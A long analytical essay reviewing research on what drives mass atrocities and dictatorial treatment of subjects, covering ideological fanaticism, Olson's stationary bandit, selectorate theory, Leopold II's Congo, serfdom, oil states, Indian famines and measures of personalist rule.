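*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) concludes that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. It defines a fanatic as someone who is completely certain of his beliefs, divides humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", and is willing to use any means, including mass violence. The eight include the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, whose leader believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, and the regimes of Stalin, Mao and Hitler. The exceptions are the First World War and the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, whose main motive was greed.

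The study began with 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68 percent, so the result depends largely on a few cases. The study included only intentional mass killing, leaving out famines and epidemics that the researchers judged accidental. They decided case by case whether fanaticism was among the few most important causes. In a wider count of events with more than 500,000 deaths, they attribute 69 percent of the deaths to fanatical actors and 16 percent to non-fanatical ones.

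They acknowledge that they are not historians and that many of their decisions are debatable. Some of those decisions affect their count of eight fanatical cases out of ten. They split the Second World War into three entries and count all three as fanatical. Treating it as one entry would leave six fanatical cases out of eight, with two more events needed to bring the list back to ten. Adjusting for world population would have added the Napoleonic Wars and reduced the number of fanatical cases from eight to seven. They also included deaths from hunger and disease in the Taiping Rebellion, because the records are too poor to separate them, but tried to exclude such deaths from twentieth-century cases. None of these changes would overturn the finding that most of the deaths involved fanatical movements.

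It is less clear whether fanaticism caused those deaths. A reader who replied to the study argued that people commit atrocities when they are much stronger than their victims, that just as many would have died without ideology, and that the remedy is to spread power out. The reader's examples were the Mongols, who conquered much of Asia because they had a better way of fighting, and the Europeans, who took the Americas and Australia because they had better weapons. Starting in 1800 favors the ideological explanation, since it leaves out the Mongols and most of the Atlantic slave trade.

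Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, combines the two views. In his model, the basic motive for atrocities is to acquire territory, and a shared identity adds to that motive by dividing people into "us" and "them". Using data from 1800 to 2020, he finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. One would also expect religion to be associated with atrocities if rulers who wanted land used it to recruit soldiers.

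One reply to the argument about power is that the United States was far stronger than any rival between about 1990 and 2015, and those years were unusually peaceful. An imbalance of power therefore cannot be enough to cause mass killing, but it may be necessary, since fanatics without power kill few people. The reader who blamed conquest on power made an exception for Stalin's purge, which he considered useless and self-destructive and blamed on ideology. Gregory and his co-authors explain the same purge as a calculation.

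Other critics object that the study undercounts killing in defence of liberal order. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies, encouraged by the United States, killed at least 500,000 people whom they accused of communism. A count by regime would assign those deaths to Indonesia's generals. One answer is that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings, and that American support for them violated liberal principles. That may be right, but communists similarly say that Stalin's killings violated communist principles. If every atrocity committed in the name of a moderate creed counts as fanaticism, almost no evidence could contradict the theory.

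The study's treatment of famine has a larger effect. Althaus and his co-authors exclude the famines in British India, which they say killed 25 to 30 million people, because the government did not intend them. But British officials knew people were starving, and they limited relief partly because they believed in free markets. Including these famines, and treating Victorian Britain as a democracy, would raise the share of deaths attributed to democracies from less than 3 percent to about a tenth. Fanatical actors would still account for more than 60 percent.

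### Malice and mismanagement

A contrary claim is that dictators have killed more people through mismanagement than through malice, perhaps ten times as many or more. The obvious example is the Great Leap famine, whose roughly 30 million deaths Althaus et al. exclude from their count because they consider them unintended.

It is very unlikely that dictators in general have killed ten times as many people through mismanagement as through malice. The study attributes 229 million deaths from mass violence to authoritarian and totalitarian governments, so mismanagement would have to account for more than two billion deaths since 1800. But many of those 229 million died in wars, which are not always a matter of malice. The claim is more plausible for communist governments in peacetime. Stalin's police shot 687,000 people in the terror, while the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933 killed several million.

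Whether those several million died by mistake depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a ruler executes 1 million people and his policies cause a famine that kills 10 million. Two million of them die before he hears of the famine, and the other 8 million die after, because he keeps taking grain to sell abroad. If malice means wanting people to die, mismanagement killed ten times as many people as malice. If malice also includes deaths he knew about and could have prevented, it killed 9 million and mismanagement killed 2 million.

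Real famines are hard to divide this way because historians have to work out what the ruler knew and when. Mao changed course within months of learning about the deaths in Xinyang, which suggests that his own error had played a large part. Stalin's case looks worse. In January 1933 he and Molotov ordered the police to block starving peasants from leaving Ukraine, so he knew they were trying to escape. But his government sent some grain back that spring, and historians still disagree about whether he wanted Ukrainians to die or merely put other goals first. Althaus and his co-authors count this famine as intentional because they judge that Stalin deliberately made it worse.

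### If the ruler were safe and well informed

Better information would weaken the explanation from error more than any other. A ruler who saw the true harvest figures in time, and who wanted his people to live, would not take grain they needed to survive. Indifference would remain an explanation, because better information would not stop a ruler who already knows that people are dying and accepts it.

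Killing out of fear should also decline. In the economists' model, accurate police reduce the number of innocent victims to zero, and a ruler who can tolerate all of his enemies kills no one. But the ruler has to feel safe as well as be safe. In 1937 Stalin had more control over his country than almost any ruler before him, and it did not reassure him. A ruler whose doctrine holds that enemies are always hiding can stay afraid whatever his police tell him.

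Safety would not weaken a ruler's cruelty or wish to destroy a particular group, and it might remove one reason to hold back. Better information could make ideological killing worse, because it would help the killers find their victims. When Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, the country had unusually thorough population registers that listed people's religion. Historians cite these registers as one reason why about three-quarters of the country's Jews were killed, compared with about a quarter in France.

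## Did rulers treat people worse when they needed them less?

A ruler who has no wish to kill his subjects may still let them go hungry or drive them off land he wants. A common and partly correct explanation for why some rulers took better care of people than others is that they looked after the people they needed. Rulers needed some people for their work and taxes and others for their political support. Being needed for work did little to protect people who could not refuse to do it.

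### The settled bandit

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts with a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best form of government because a king owns his country and, like the owner of a house, repairs what is broken. Olson, an economist, believed in democracy but thought the villager had a point. His example is Feng Yuxiang, an early twentieth-century Chinese warlord who taxed people heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

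A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, so people have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a share of the harvest every year. He collects more if he leaves people enough to make work worthwhile, and he has reason to forbid murder and to pay for things that raise output. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

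If a ruler takes a third of everyone's income, a canal that costs 10 and raises output by 40 brings him about 13 in extra tax, so he builds it. If the canal would raise output by only 20, he would get less than 7 and would not build it, even though the country would gain twice what it cost. He also has reason to keep raising taxes until a further increase would discourage so much work that his revenue fell. Voters who controlled the government would stop sooner, because they would lose part of their own earnings as well as tax revenue.

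The argument depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last twenty years does better to leave it with its owner, but one who expects to last only five does better to seize it.

It also depends on the ruler living off what his subjects produce. If most of his income comes from elsewhere, he gains little from the canal. If his subjects live on land that would earn him more without them, he has a reason to remove them.

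In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats rulers too much like profit-maximizing businesses, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson recognized that autocrats want armies, prestige and territory more than personal luxuries. But Stalin and Mao both wrecked their own countries' farms, even though rulers who want those things still need revenue.

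### Paying the people who keep the ruler in power

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors base their selectorate theory on the ruler's need for support. The selectorate consists of the people who have some say in choosing the leader and some chance of joining his winning coalition. To keep the coalition loyal, he must give its members at least as much as they would expect from a rival. He can use private goods, such as cash and government jobs, which only his supporters receive, or public goods, such as clean water and honest courts, which benefit everyone.

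Suppose each supporter must receive 5 units to stay loyal, and a public good worth 5 to each person costs 800. A ruler with 20 supporters can pay them privately for 100, so he does that and the public gets nothing. With 400 supporters, private payments would cost 2,000, so he provides the public good instead, which is cheaper whenever he has more than 160 supporters. Everyone else in the country also benefits from the public good, although he doesn't need their support.

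Under the theory, a ruler with no supporters to pay does not have to spend anything. He might still provide the public good if it raised tax revenue by more than 800, for the same reason that Olson's bandit builds a canal. Otherwise, whether he provides it depends on what he wants.

Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, accepts that a ruler with money left over can spend it on good works, as he says Lee Kuan Yew did in Singapore and Deng Xiaoping did in China. But he thinks few autocrats want to, and that most who do have bad ideas about how. He includes Mao among these, believing that Mao sincerely wanted to help the poor.

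Small coalitions are also cheap to keep loyal, because a supporter who helps a rival take power cannot be sure the rival will keep him on. In the mathematical version of the theory, his chance of being kept is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 20 supporters out of 10,000 eligible people, a defector has one chance in 500 of a lasting place under the next ruler. If the ruler needs 400 out of 800, the chance is one in two. So rulers who can choose prefer a small coalition drawn from a large pool.

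Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, also consider where the ruler's money comes from. Oil and foreign aid bring in revenue even if the population is sick, uneducated and idle. Some public goods, such as a free press and the right to assemble, make people more productive but also help them organize a revolt. A ruler who depends on taxes loses revenue if he takes these away, while a ruler with oil still has his oil income. They found that when threatened with revolution, governments with oil or aid tended to cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian, while governments without such income tended to provide more public goods and democratize.

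The main statistical criticism is of the evidence in the theory's founding book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The book's measure of coalition size came from standard data on democracy, and was highly correlated with democracy itself. Democracies might treat people better because their leaders need many supporters, or for some other reason, such as a free press. The book tried to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy, but *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that the book's method attributed everything the two measures had in common to coalition size, which was equivalent to leaving democracy out of the analysis.

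When Clarke and Stone corrected the method, 28 of the book's 70 results were no longer statistically significant, and five became significant in the opposite direction. The book had estimated that people live about 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest. Clarke and Stone judged this figure more than four times too large.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted that the method was wrong. They ran new tests without it and found that coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced a measure that generally predicted government policy better than eight standard measures of regime type, even among non-democracies. But the theory's own authors produced both results.

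Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson argue in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* that the theory's central terms are hard to apply to dictatorships. Many dictatorships have no working rules for choosing a leader, so it is unclear who belongs to the winning coalition or how large it is. The data support a link between broader political power and better treatment, but do not show whether the number of supporters causes it.

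### Leopold's two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State in central Africa. Bueno de Mesquita calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled both countries at the same time under very different constraints.

In Belgium, Leopold had to work with a parliament. He regretted the limits on his power, and twice removed governments whose policies he disliked. But in 1886 he supported a large public works programme to reduce unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law that banned the employment of children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours a day.

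Most of the workers whom the law protected could not vote. Early in Leopold's reign, only about 2 percent of Belgians could (137,000 of nearly six million). But in 1886 workers struck and rioted across the industrial south until soldiers shot some of them, and Parliament gave all adult men the vote in 1893 only after a general strike. So fear of unrest probably contributed as much to the reforms as the size of Leopold's coalition did.

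Leopold never visited the Congo. His rule there depended on the Force Publique, a force of hired officers and African soldiers. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, describes how the state claimed most of the rubber-bearing forest in 1891 and leased large parts of it to private companies in which it held a stake. In the territory of one company, Abir, an agent listed the men in each village and demanded four kilos of dry rubber from each man every fortnight. Armed sentries lived in the villages at the villagers' expense and flogged, imprisoned or shot men who fell behind.

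When a village repeatedly missed its rubber quota, soldiers massacred people and burned houses and crops. They cut off the hands of the dead to prove to their officers that they had killed rebels, and they mutilated living people too. A soldier told a Danish missionary that the commissioner had promised to shorten the soldiers' service if they brought in plenty of hands. By 1900, rubber revenue had turned the state's budget deficits into large surpluses.

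No one knows how many people died, because nobody had counted the population in 1885 and officials left most deaths unrecorded. Some historians think the population fell by about half, which would mean millions of deaths. Bueno de Mesquita puts the number killed at up to ten million. Guido Gryseels, director of Belgium's Royal Museum for Central Africa, told China Daily that more than ten million was impossible and that the number was probably between one and two million.

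Epidemics of sleeping sickness and smallpox killed many people, and fewer children were born. Roes argues that the regime was still partly to blame, because forced labour exhausted people and disease spread along the state's transport routes. Historians disagree about whether the deaths amounted to genocide, a dispute that *The Crime of the Congo* (2023) traces to Adam Hochschild's 1998 book.

Leopold treated the Congolese badly even though he needed their labour for almost all of his income from the colony. A settled bandit should have kept them alive and healthy, but Leopold had reason to hurry because rubber prices were high and would fall once new plantations in Asia matured. His agents earned commissions and would soon go home, so they had even less reason to care about the next decade. The Congolese had no vote in Belgium or the Congo, and if they refused to work, soldiers could shoot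 them.

Belgium and the Congo also differed in ways that had little to do with how many supporters Leopold needed. Most Belgians never saw what happened in the Congo, and racism made it easier for Europeans to excuse it. Wild rubber grew across an enormous forest, where the state was too weak to supervise workers closely and relied on terror instead. Roes warns against explaining the violence by Leopold's character and greed alone. France was a republic, and it also handed territory in the neighbouring French Congo to private companies.

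To separate the effect of racism, Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the independent Congo from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was Congolese, and he also relied on a small coalition, looted the country and tortured his opponents. But by Bueno de Mesquita's figures, Mobutu was responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths and Leopold for millions. A small coalition may explain the looting, but it leaves much of the difference in deaths to be explained by race, distance and rubber. Mobutu also relied largely on copper and foreign aid for money, so he had less reason to force villagers to work.

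Belgium took over the Congo in 1908, which made the colony's administration answerable to a parliament elected by Belgian voters. The Congolese still had no say. Bueno de Mesquita considers the takeover a significant improvement, but Roes finds little evidence of a sharp change in practice. In some districts the rubber had already run out, while in others forced collection continued after 1908.

### People who were needed but could not leave

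Russian landowners depended on their serfs for nearly everything. A law code of 1649 tied peasants to their lords' estates and let lords recover runaways no matter how long ago they had fled. In 1767 Catherine the Great forbade serfs to petition her against their owners. By the late eighteenth century, owners could flog serfs, sell them without land and send them to Siberia.

The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that the need for labour helped create serfdom. Where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, peasants can leave for farms of their own or demand higher wages. Landowners have a strong reason to bind them to the land if the state will help catch runaways. After the Black Death of the fourteenth century, workers were scarce in much of Europe. In England, wages rose despite laws to hold them down, and serfdom died out. In much of eastern Europe, lords tightened their control over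 the following centuries. Workers became more valuable in both places but benefited only where they could leave.

The tsars needed nobles as army officers and officials, and rewarded them partly with serfs. Catherine gave hundreds of thousands of peasants to her favourites and other nobles. In selectorate theory's terms, the nobles belonged to the coalition and the serfs were a private good.

Serfdom also seems to have made the country poorer. Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that its abolition in 1861 substantially raised farm productivity, industrial output and peasants' nutrition. A settled bandit interested only in long-run revenue might have freed the serfs much earlier, but the tsar could not easily free them without the nobles' cooperation. Alexander II acted after Russia lost the Crimean War. He told the nobles of Moscow in 1856 that it was better to abolish serfdom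 from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below.

### People whose land was worth more than their labour

In much of North America, settlers wanted the land and had little use for the people living on it. But around the Great Lakes, French and British traders had once relied on Native hunters for furs, and both empires had wanted Native allies in their wars. The historian Richard White describes in *The Middle Ground* (1991) how Europeans gave presents to their Native allies and adapted to some Native customs, including compensation for killings.

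This arrangement broke down as American farmers moved in, and after the War of 1812 Britain no longer protected its former allies in the United States. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery, and in 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west. A common estimate is that 4,000 died.

Native Americans around the Great Lakes were treated worse as outsiders came to need them less. But settlers were also quickly growing in number, so they could take land they had been too weak to take before. The settlers' growing strength might have led to the same treatment even if the fur trade had continued.

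The United States then had one of the widest electorates in the world. Georgia's lottery spread the gains from dispossession among thousands of voters, which gave them a strong reason to support it. This fits selectorate theory, since Native Americans were outside the coalition, but it means that a large coalition can be dangerous to people outside it.

Native people whose labour was useful were not safe either. In the Andes, Spain made villages send about a seventh of their adult men each year to work in and around the silver mines of Potosí. An 1850 California law let settlers force Native people to work, while militias were massacring others.

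### Oil states

Rentier states come closer to testing what happens when a ruler needs neither taxes nor much work from his citizens, and some writers compare them to governments that might live on income from AI. If a ruler's treatment of his citizens depended only on how much he needed their output, citizens should fare badly in every rentier state.

People have fared badly in Equatorial Guinea. Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle in 1979, and companies found large oil fields there in the 1990s. At the height of the boom, output per person reached roughly 20,000 dollars a year. By the early 2020s it had fallen to about 7,000, still around four times as much as in Senegal. Yet about 70 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five, compared with about 40 in Senegal. Obiang's son and vice-president, Teodorín, owned a mansion in Paris and a fleet of luxury cars, and in 2017 a French court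 convicted him of embezzlement.

In Kuwait about 9 children in 1,000 die before five, and in Qatar about 5. Both countries are much richer than Equatorial Guinea. Output per person is more than 30,000 dollars in Kuwait and about 80,000 in Qatar. Citizens pay no income tax and receive free schooling and health care, and most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state. Greater wealth explains part of the difference in child deaths, but it can't explain why children in Equatorial Guinea are more likely to die than children in Senegal, which is much poorer.

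History may explain some of the rest. Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family relied on money from merchants, who in 1938 pressed the ruler into accepting an elected council. He dissolved it within months. The political scientist Jill Crystal argues that oil later meant the rulers no longer needed the merchants' money, and that the merchants gave up much of their political influence for a share of the wealth. Obiang faced no comparable group. His uncle had killed or driven into exile perhaps a third of the population, including many of its educated people.

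Gulf rulers also have reason to fear unrest, and with few citizens to satisfy, they can afford to be generous. In January 2011, days after protesters drove Ben Ali out of Tunisia, Kuwait's emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about 3,500 dollars) for every citizen and more than a year of free basic food, officially to mark national anniversaries. But generosity has not brought secure political rights. In May 2024, a later emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

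Foreign workers in the Gulf have often been treated badly even though the region's economies depend on them. They do most of the work in private companies and make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's residents. Under the sponsorship system called kafala, a worker's right to stay depended on his employer, who could often prevent him from changing jobs or leaving the country. Many employers confiscated passports, withheld wages or made people work in dangerous heat. Most workers had come by choice, because even these jobs paid more than they could earn at home.

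The rulers needed foreign workers as a group, but they could deport and replace any one of them. Citizens contributed much less labour but were far harder to remove. Qatar treated foreign workers somewhat better when it needed a good reputation abroad. Under international pressure before the 2022 football World Cup, it introduced a minimum wage and removed most legal restrictions on changing jobs and leaving the country, though human rights groups continued to report abuses.

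### Did self-rule end India's famines?

The last great famine under British rule killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943 and 1944, and India has had nothing comparable since. People who argue that power should be widely shared often say that famines regularly killed millions in British India and stopped as soon as India became independent in 1947, much of which is true.

But large famines had already become rare before independence. From the 1880s British officials had Famine Codes, which set out when to open relief works and distribute food, and railways could carry grain to places that had none. Between the early 1900s and the Bengal famine of 1943, India had no famine on that scale.

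The Bengal famine came during the Second World War, after Japan had conquered Burma and cut off its rice exports and food prices in Bengal had soared. The authorities never declared a famine under India's famine codes, and the government in London refused many requests for ships to bring grain. Within Bengal, officials and employers prioritized feeding Calcutta workers they considered essential to the war, while people in the countryside starved. Few other cases fit the idea that rulers look after the people they need as well as this one does.

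The economist Amartya Sen argues that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and politicians who ignore it may lose the next election. In the early 1970s, after severe drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra, the government employed almost five million people on relief works. Demographers estimate that roughly 100,000 more people died than in normal years, but the number would probably have been much higher without relief.

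Independence without secure democracy has not been enough to prevent famine. China was independent during the Great Leap famine. Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, three years after it broke away from Pakistan, under an elected but increasingly authoritarian government. Foreign help also mattered, as when American wheat helped to prevent mass starvation after drought struck the Indian state of Bihar in 1966.

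Indian democracy was also much better at preventing famines than at reducing ordinary hunger and disease. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze found that India had almost four million more deaths a year in the 1980s than it would have had at China's death rate. At that rate, the extra deaths matched the toll of China's Great Leap famine every eight years, without a crisis that would force India's politicians to act.

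## How does personalist rule differ from other dictatorship?

A dictator's colleagues can sometimes restrain him, though most of his subjects can do little. Leonid Brezhnev governed the Soviet Union for 18 years alongside men who had removed his predecessor and could have removed him. Stalin had ruled the same country through the same party, yet by 1937 none of his colleagues could stop him. Datasets that assign each regime a single type classify both men's rule as party rule. To capture the difference, Geddes, Wright and Frantz also gave every dictator a personalism score for each year he was in power.

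### Eight questions about a dictator

The personalism score depends on eight questions, four about the ruling party and high office and four about the armed forces and police.

Kim Il-sung of North Korea is a useful example because he began with powerful partners and got rid of nearly all of them. Soviet occupation forces put him in charge after the Second World War. Song and Wright, in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*, dated each step he took, so he can be scored just before he invaded South Korea in June 1950 and again in 1968.

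| Has the ruler... | Early 1950 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| made high office depend on loyalty to him? | No | Yes: his brother had run the department that supervised the army and government for the party |
| created a new party to support him after taking power? | No | No |
| taken control of appointments to the party's executive committee? | No | Yes, after the purges of 1956 |
| turned that committee into a rubber stamp, or done without one? | No | Yes |
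| taken personal control of the security services? | No | Yes, after purging a former interior minister in 1955 |
| promoted officers for loyalty, or from his own group? | Yes: his old guerrilla comrades held most senior posts | Yes |
| created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to himself? | No | No |
| jailed or killed officers from other groups without a fair trial? | No | Yes, from December 1950 |

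Kim's count rises from one to six, though some of the answers are judgement calls. In 1955, for example, he created a military unit in Pyongyang outside the normal chain of command. Song and Wright treat this as evidence that he controlled the security services, but another researcher might have called it a new force loyal to him and raised his count to seven.

The published score is more than a count, because some steps take more power than others. It comes from a statistical model that also suits school exams, where a hard question reveals more about a strong pupil than an easy one does. The chance that a ruler has taken a given step is

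1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ruler's personal power, b is how difficult the step is, and a is how sharply the step separates strong rulers from weak ones. Suppose a is 2 throughout, b is −1 for promoting loyal officers, and b is 1 for taming the party committee. A ruler with θ = 0 then has an 88 percent chance of having promoted loyal officers and a 12 percent chance of having tamed the committee. For a ruler with θ = 1, the chances are 98 and 50 percent. Researchers work backwards from the eight answers to the most likely θ and put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The average dictator scores about 0.37.

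Once a ruler has taken a step that counts toward his score, coders generally keep marking it "yes" for the rest of his time in office, so scores tend to rise. Some of the apparent growth in a dictator's power over a long career therefore comes from the scoring method.

Wright found that personalism is largely unrelated to how undemocratic a country is on the usual scales. For example, Venezuela under Hugo Chávez held contested elections while he concentrated power in himself. The Soviet Union after Stalin allowed no contested elections, but its leaders shared power.

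Researchers agree much less about which dictatorships are personalist than about which countries are dictatorships. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares six measures of personalism. Most pairs had a correlation of around 0.2, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Correlations among eight measures that separate autocracies from democracies ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. Even Geddes, Wright and Frantz's yearly personalism score has a correlation of only 0.43 with their own older, fixed classification. The measures give conflicting results for Mao's China, and for Iran under both the shah and the ayatollahs.

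### From a committee to one man

Kim Il-sung's guerrillas were a minority in the early North Korean leadership. They shared power with Soviet officials of Korean descent, communists who had fled from the south, and Koreans who had fought alongside the Chinese communists. Kim used these factions against one another. In 1951 he had Ho Ka'i, the leading Soviet Korean in the party, purge the southerners for supposed treason, and then he purged Ho. He dismissed the most senior general with Chinese connections shortly before letting Chinese and North Korean commanders run the Korean War together.

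In 1956 Kim's remaining rivals tried to restore collective leadership while he was travelling abroad. He heard about the plan, postponed the party meeting and organized his supporters. The Soviet Union and China sent a joint delegation to make him reinstate the men he had expelled, but Mao warned the Soviet envoy against toppling him. By 1961 the rival factions held less than a tenth of the seats on the party's Central Committee.

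Song and Wright argue that Kim succeeded because these groups had never had to work together to win power. A ruler has to bargain with the whole of a united party or army, but if it is divided he can bargain with each faction separately and use one to spy on another. Foreign protection also helped, because Kim could sack experienced commanders while Chinese troops defended the country. Vietnam's communists, by contrast, had fought for decades as one organization, and their leader Lê Duẩn never scored above the average for dictators worldwide.

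A party is less likely to restrain a leader who built it himself. Erica Frantz told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that groups like the movement Chávez created to launch his career are unlikely to resist their founders later. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite research showing that personalism also rises with a country's oil income, because a ruler with oil can pay for supporters without sharing power.

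They also traced the order in which 466 dictators took the eight steps. Most of those who increased their control over the army began by promoting loyal officers, usually in their first year. Only seven began with a purge alone, and they lasted less than four years on average. Rulers who purged later, as a separate second step, averaged 16 years, but that does not show that waiting made them safe, because they had to survive about six years to reach the second step. Ninety-three dictators took none of the steps, and Brezhnev lasted the longest of them.

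Personalist regimes grew from 23 percent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 percent in 2010, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021). Some of that increase probably came from the collapse of communist party regimes between 1989 and 1991, which raised the share of every other type.

### After a failed coup

After Muammar Qaddafi and other young officers overthrew Libya's king in 1969, he chaired a council of twelve. In 1972 he handed the post of prime minister to a colleague, and in 1974 he gave up his other administrative duties to write revolutionary theory. In 1975, some council members and a group of army officers tried and failed to overthrow him. Qaddafi cut the council to five members, abolished it two years later, and began giving sensitive army and security posts to men from his own tribe. His personalism score rose by 62 percent.

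Other dictators who survived coups followed a similar path. The average dictator's score rises by 0.06 in a year when he survives a coup attempt, compared with 0.009 in a year without one. Most of the increase comes in the first two years, and it is larger for control of the security forces than for control of the party.

A failed coup gives a ruler a reason to take more power and shows him who his enemies are, because officers who were hiding their views have to choose a side. Once he has removed those who sided against him, the remaining officers find it harder to threaten him with another coup. Those who stayed loyal may also accept his new guards and promotions because they would have lost their positions if the plotters had won.

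The power grab may also come first and provoke the coup. In December 1967 Algeria's ruler, Houari Boumédiène, dismissed or reassigned five members of his ruling council, including allies of the army commander, Tahar Zbiri. Within days Zbiri sent tanks towards Algiers. After loyal forces stopped them, Boumédiène abolished the general staff and took direct command of the army. The failed coup sped up the power grab he had already begun.

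Algeria seems atypical, since average scores are flat or fall slightly in the three years before a failed coup. A comparison of 23 rulers who survived coups with others whose scores had followed a similar path also shows a gap of 0.06 after one year. Failed assassinations and outbreaks of civil war frighten rulers too, but no similar jump in scores follows them, which suggests that fear alone is not the cause. Purges are an obvious response to a coup and count towards the score, but the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* reports that they do not explain the result. Over a ruler's whole career the effect is weaker and statistically uncertain, partly because many dictators also gain power gradually without ever facing a coup attempt.

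### Repression and mass killing

In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) used the graded scores and found that repression increases and respect for human rights declines as one man gains more power within a dictatorship. This fits Chin and colleagues' finding that rulers with personal control of their security forces respond more harshly to mass protests.

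The link between personalism and repression is partly built into the measure, because jailing or killing officers without a fair trial raises a ruler's personalism score and is itself a form of repression. A threat to the ruler could also increase both. A dictator who has just survived a coup is likely to arrest more people and to put his relatives in charge of the police, and he might have made the arrests even if his colleagues had kept their power. The yearly scores at least let researchers follow the same regime as its ruler gains power, which is better than comparing countries as different as Iraq and Singapore.

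Rule by a party or a junta can be just as murderous as personalist rule. In 1950 and 1951 China's new communist government executed about 712,000 people as counter-revolutionaries, by its own count, when Mao's senior colleagues still had real influence. North Vietnam's communists executed thousands of people during their land reform in the 1950s, under a leadership that scores low for personalism. Argentina's generals replaced one another as president between 1976 and 1983, and an official commission later documented almost 9,000 disappearances under their rule.

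Stalin and Mao make the comparison harder. Researchers who give each regime one permanent label attribute all the deaths under both men to party rule. If the label can change from year to year, Stalin's terror of 1937 and 1938 falls under personal rule. The deadlier famine of 1932 and 1933 is still hard to classify, because Stalin was already dominant but had not yet destroyed the old party leadership.

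An organized party can also do things that most strongmen cannot, because it has members in every village who can collect grain, denounce neighbours and run a campaign of arrests. A ruler can become more violent when he loses the colleagues who might oppose him, but colleagues who share his doctrine may not want to stop him. Mobutu, whose rule was highly personal, killed far fewer people than the Chinese Communist Party did, even relative to population.

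### Economic growth

Under one of the classifications that Blattman and colleagues used, personalist autocracies grew by an average of 1.37 percent a year between 1961 and 2010, compared with 2.31 percent for other autocracies and 2.4 percent for democracies. An extra percentage point of growth each year makes a country 64 percent richer after fifty years.

These averages could mean that strongmen tend to rule countries that would have grown slowly anyway. Blattman and colleagues therefore compared each country with itself before and after changes of regime. They accounted for worldwide booms and slumps, and for each country's income in the previous four years, because regimes often fall during recessions. Their model estimates the effect of autocracy of any kind separately from the additional effect of personalist rule.

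The paper first compares autocracies as a whole with democracies. Under five of eight definitions of autocracy, a country that became an autocracy had 0.5 to 0.8 percent less income in the first year than if it had remained a democracy. The paper then separates personalist regimes from other autocracies, using seven pairings of an autocracy definition with a personalism measure. In three of the seven, personalist autocracies had about 1 percent less income than other autocracies in the first year. The other autocracies did not differ reliably from democracies in any of them.

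If the regime stays in place and 96 percent of each year's loss carries over into the next, a 1 percent annual loss will leave income about 8 percent lower after ten years.

The case against personalist rule is less solid than these three results suggest, because they come from only two measures of personalism. Two of the results use a measure based on the offices a ruler holds and his freedom from the party and army. The third uses a count of the branches of government that can block a change of policy. The yearly score that Kim's example illustrates shows no growth penalty. The older classification by Geddes, Wright and Frantz shows a larger and usually significant penalty, but only when the researchers replace their main income figures with other series. The overall pattern is similar across the eight GDP series they tried. The finding that other autocracies match democracies is also imprecise,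 and the main comparisons don't rule out a loss of more than half a percent.

Knutsen (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from a much longer record, which covers more than 180 countries and other political units going back to 1789. Single-party autocracies appear to grow faster than personalist ones. Growth also varies more among autocracies than among democracies, so an average is little help in predicting growth under a particular dictator. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda include poor economic performance among the outcomes that earlier research links to personalism, but that link is less certain than the one with repression because the newer measures disagree.

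Personalism could slow growth by making investors nervous, since no party or parliament can credibly promise to protect a factory from the ruler. Blattman and colleagues found lower private investment under personalist rule, but no drop in public investment, when they used the measure based on offices and freedom from constraint. They found fewer children in school and more child deaths when they used the measure based on vetoes.

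The main threat to a causal reading is trouble that does not yet show in the income figures. If a country is sliding towards civil war, a strongman may take over because of the danger, and the war may then shrink the economy. The previous four years of income would not reveal this. Oil could also create a misleading link, since it helps rulers escape their colleagues' control and can make growth erratic.

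### War and nuclear weapons

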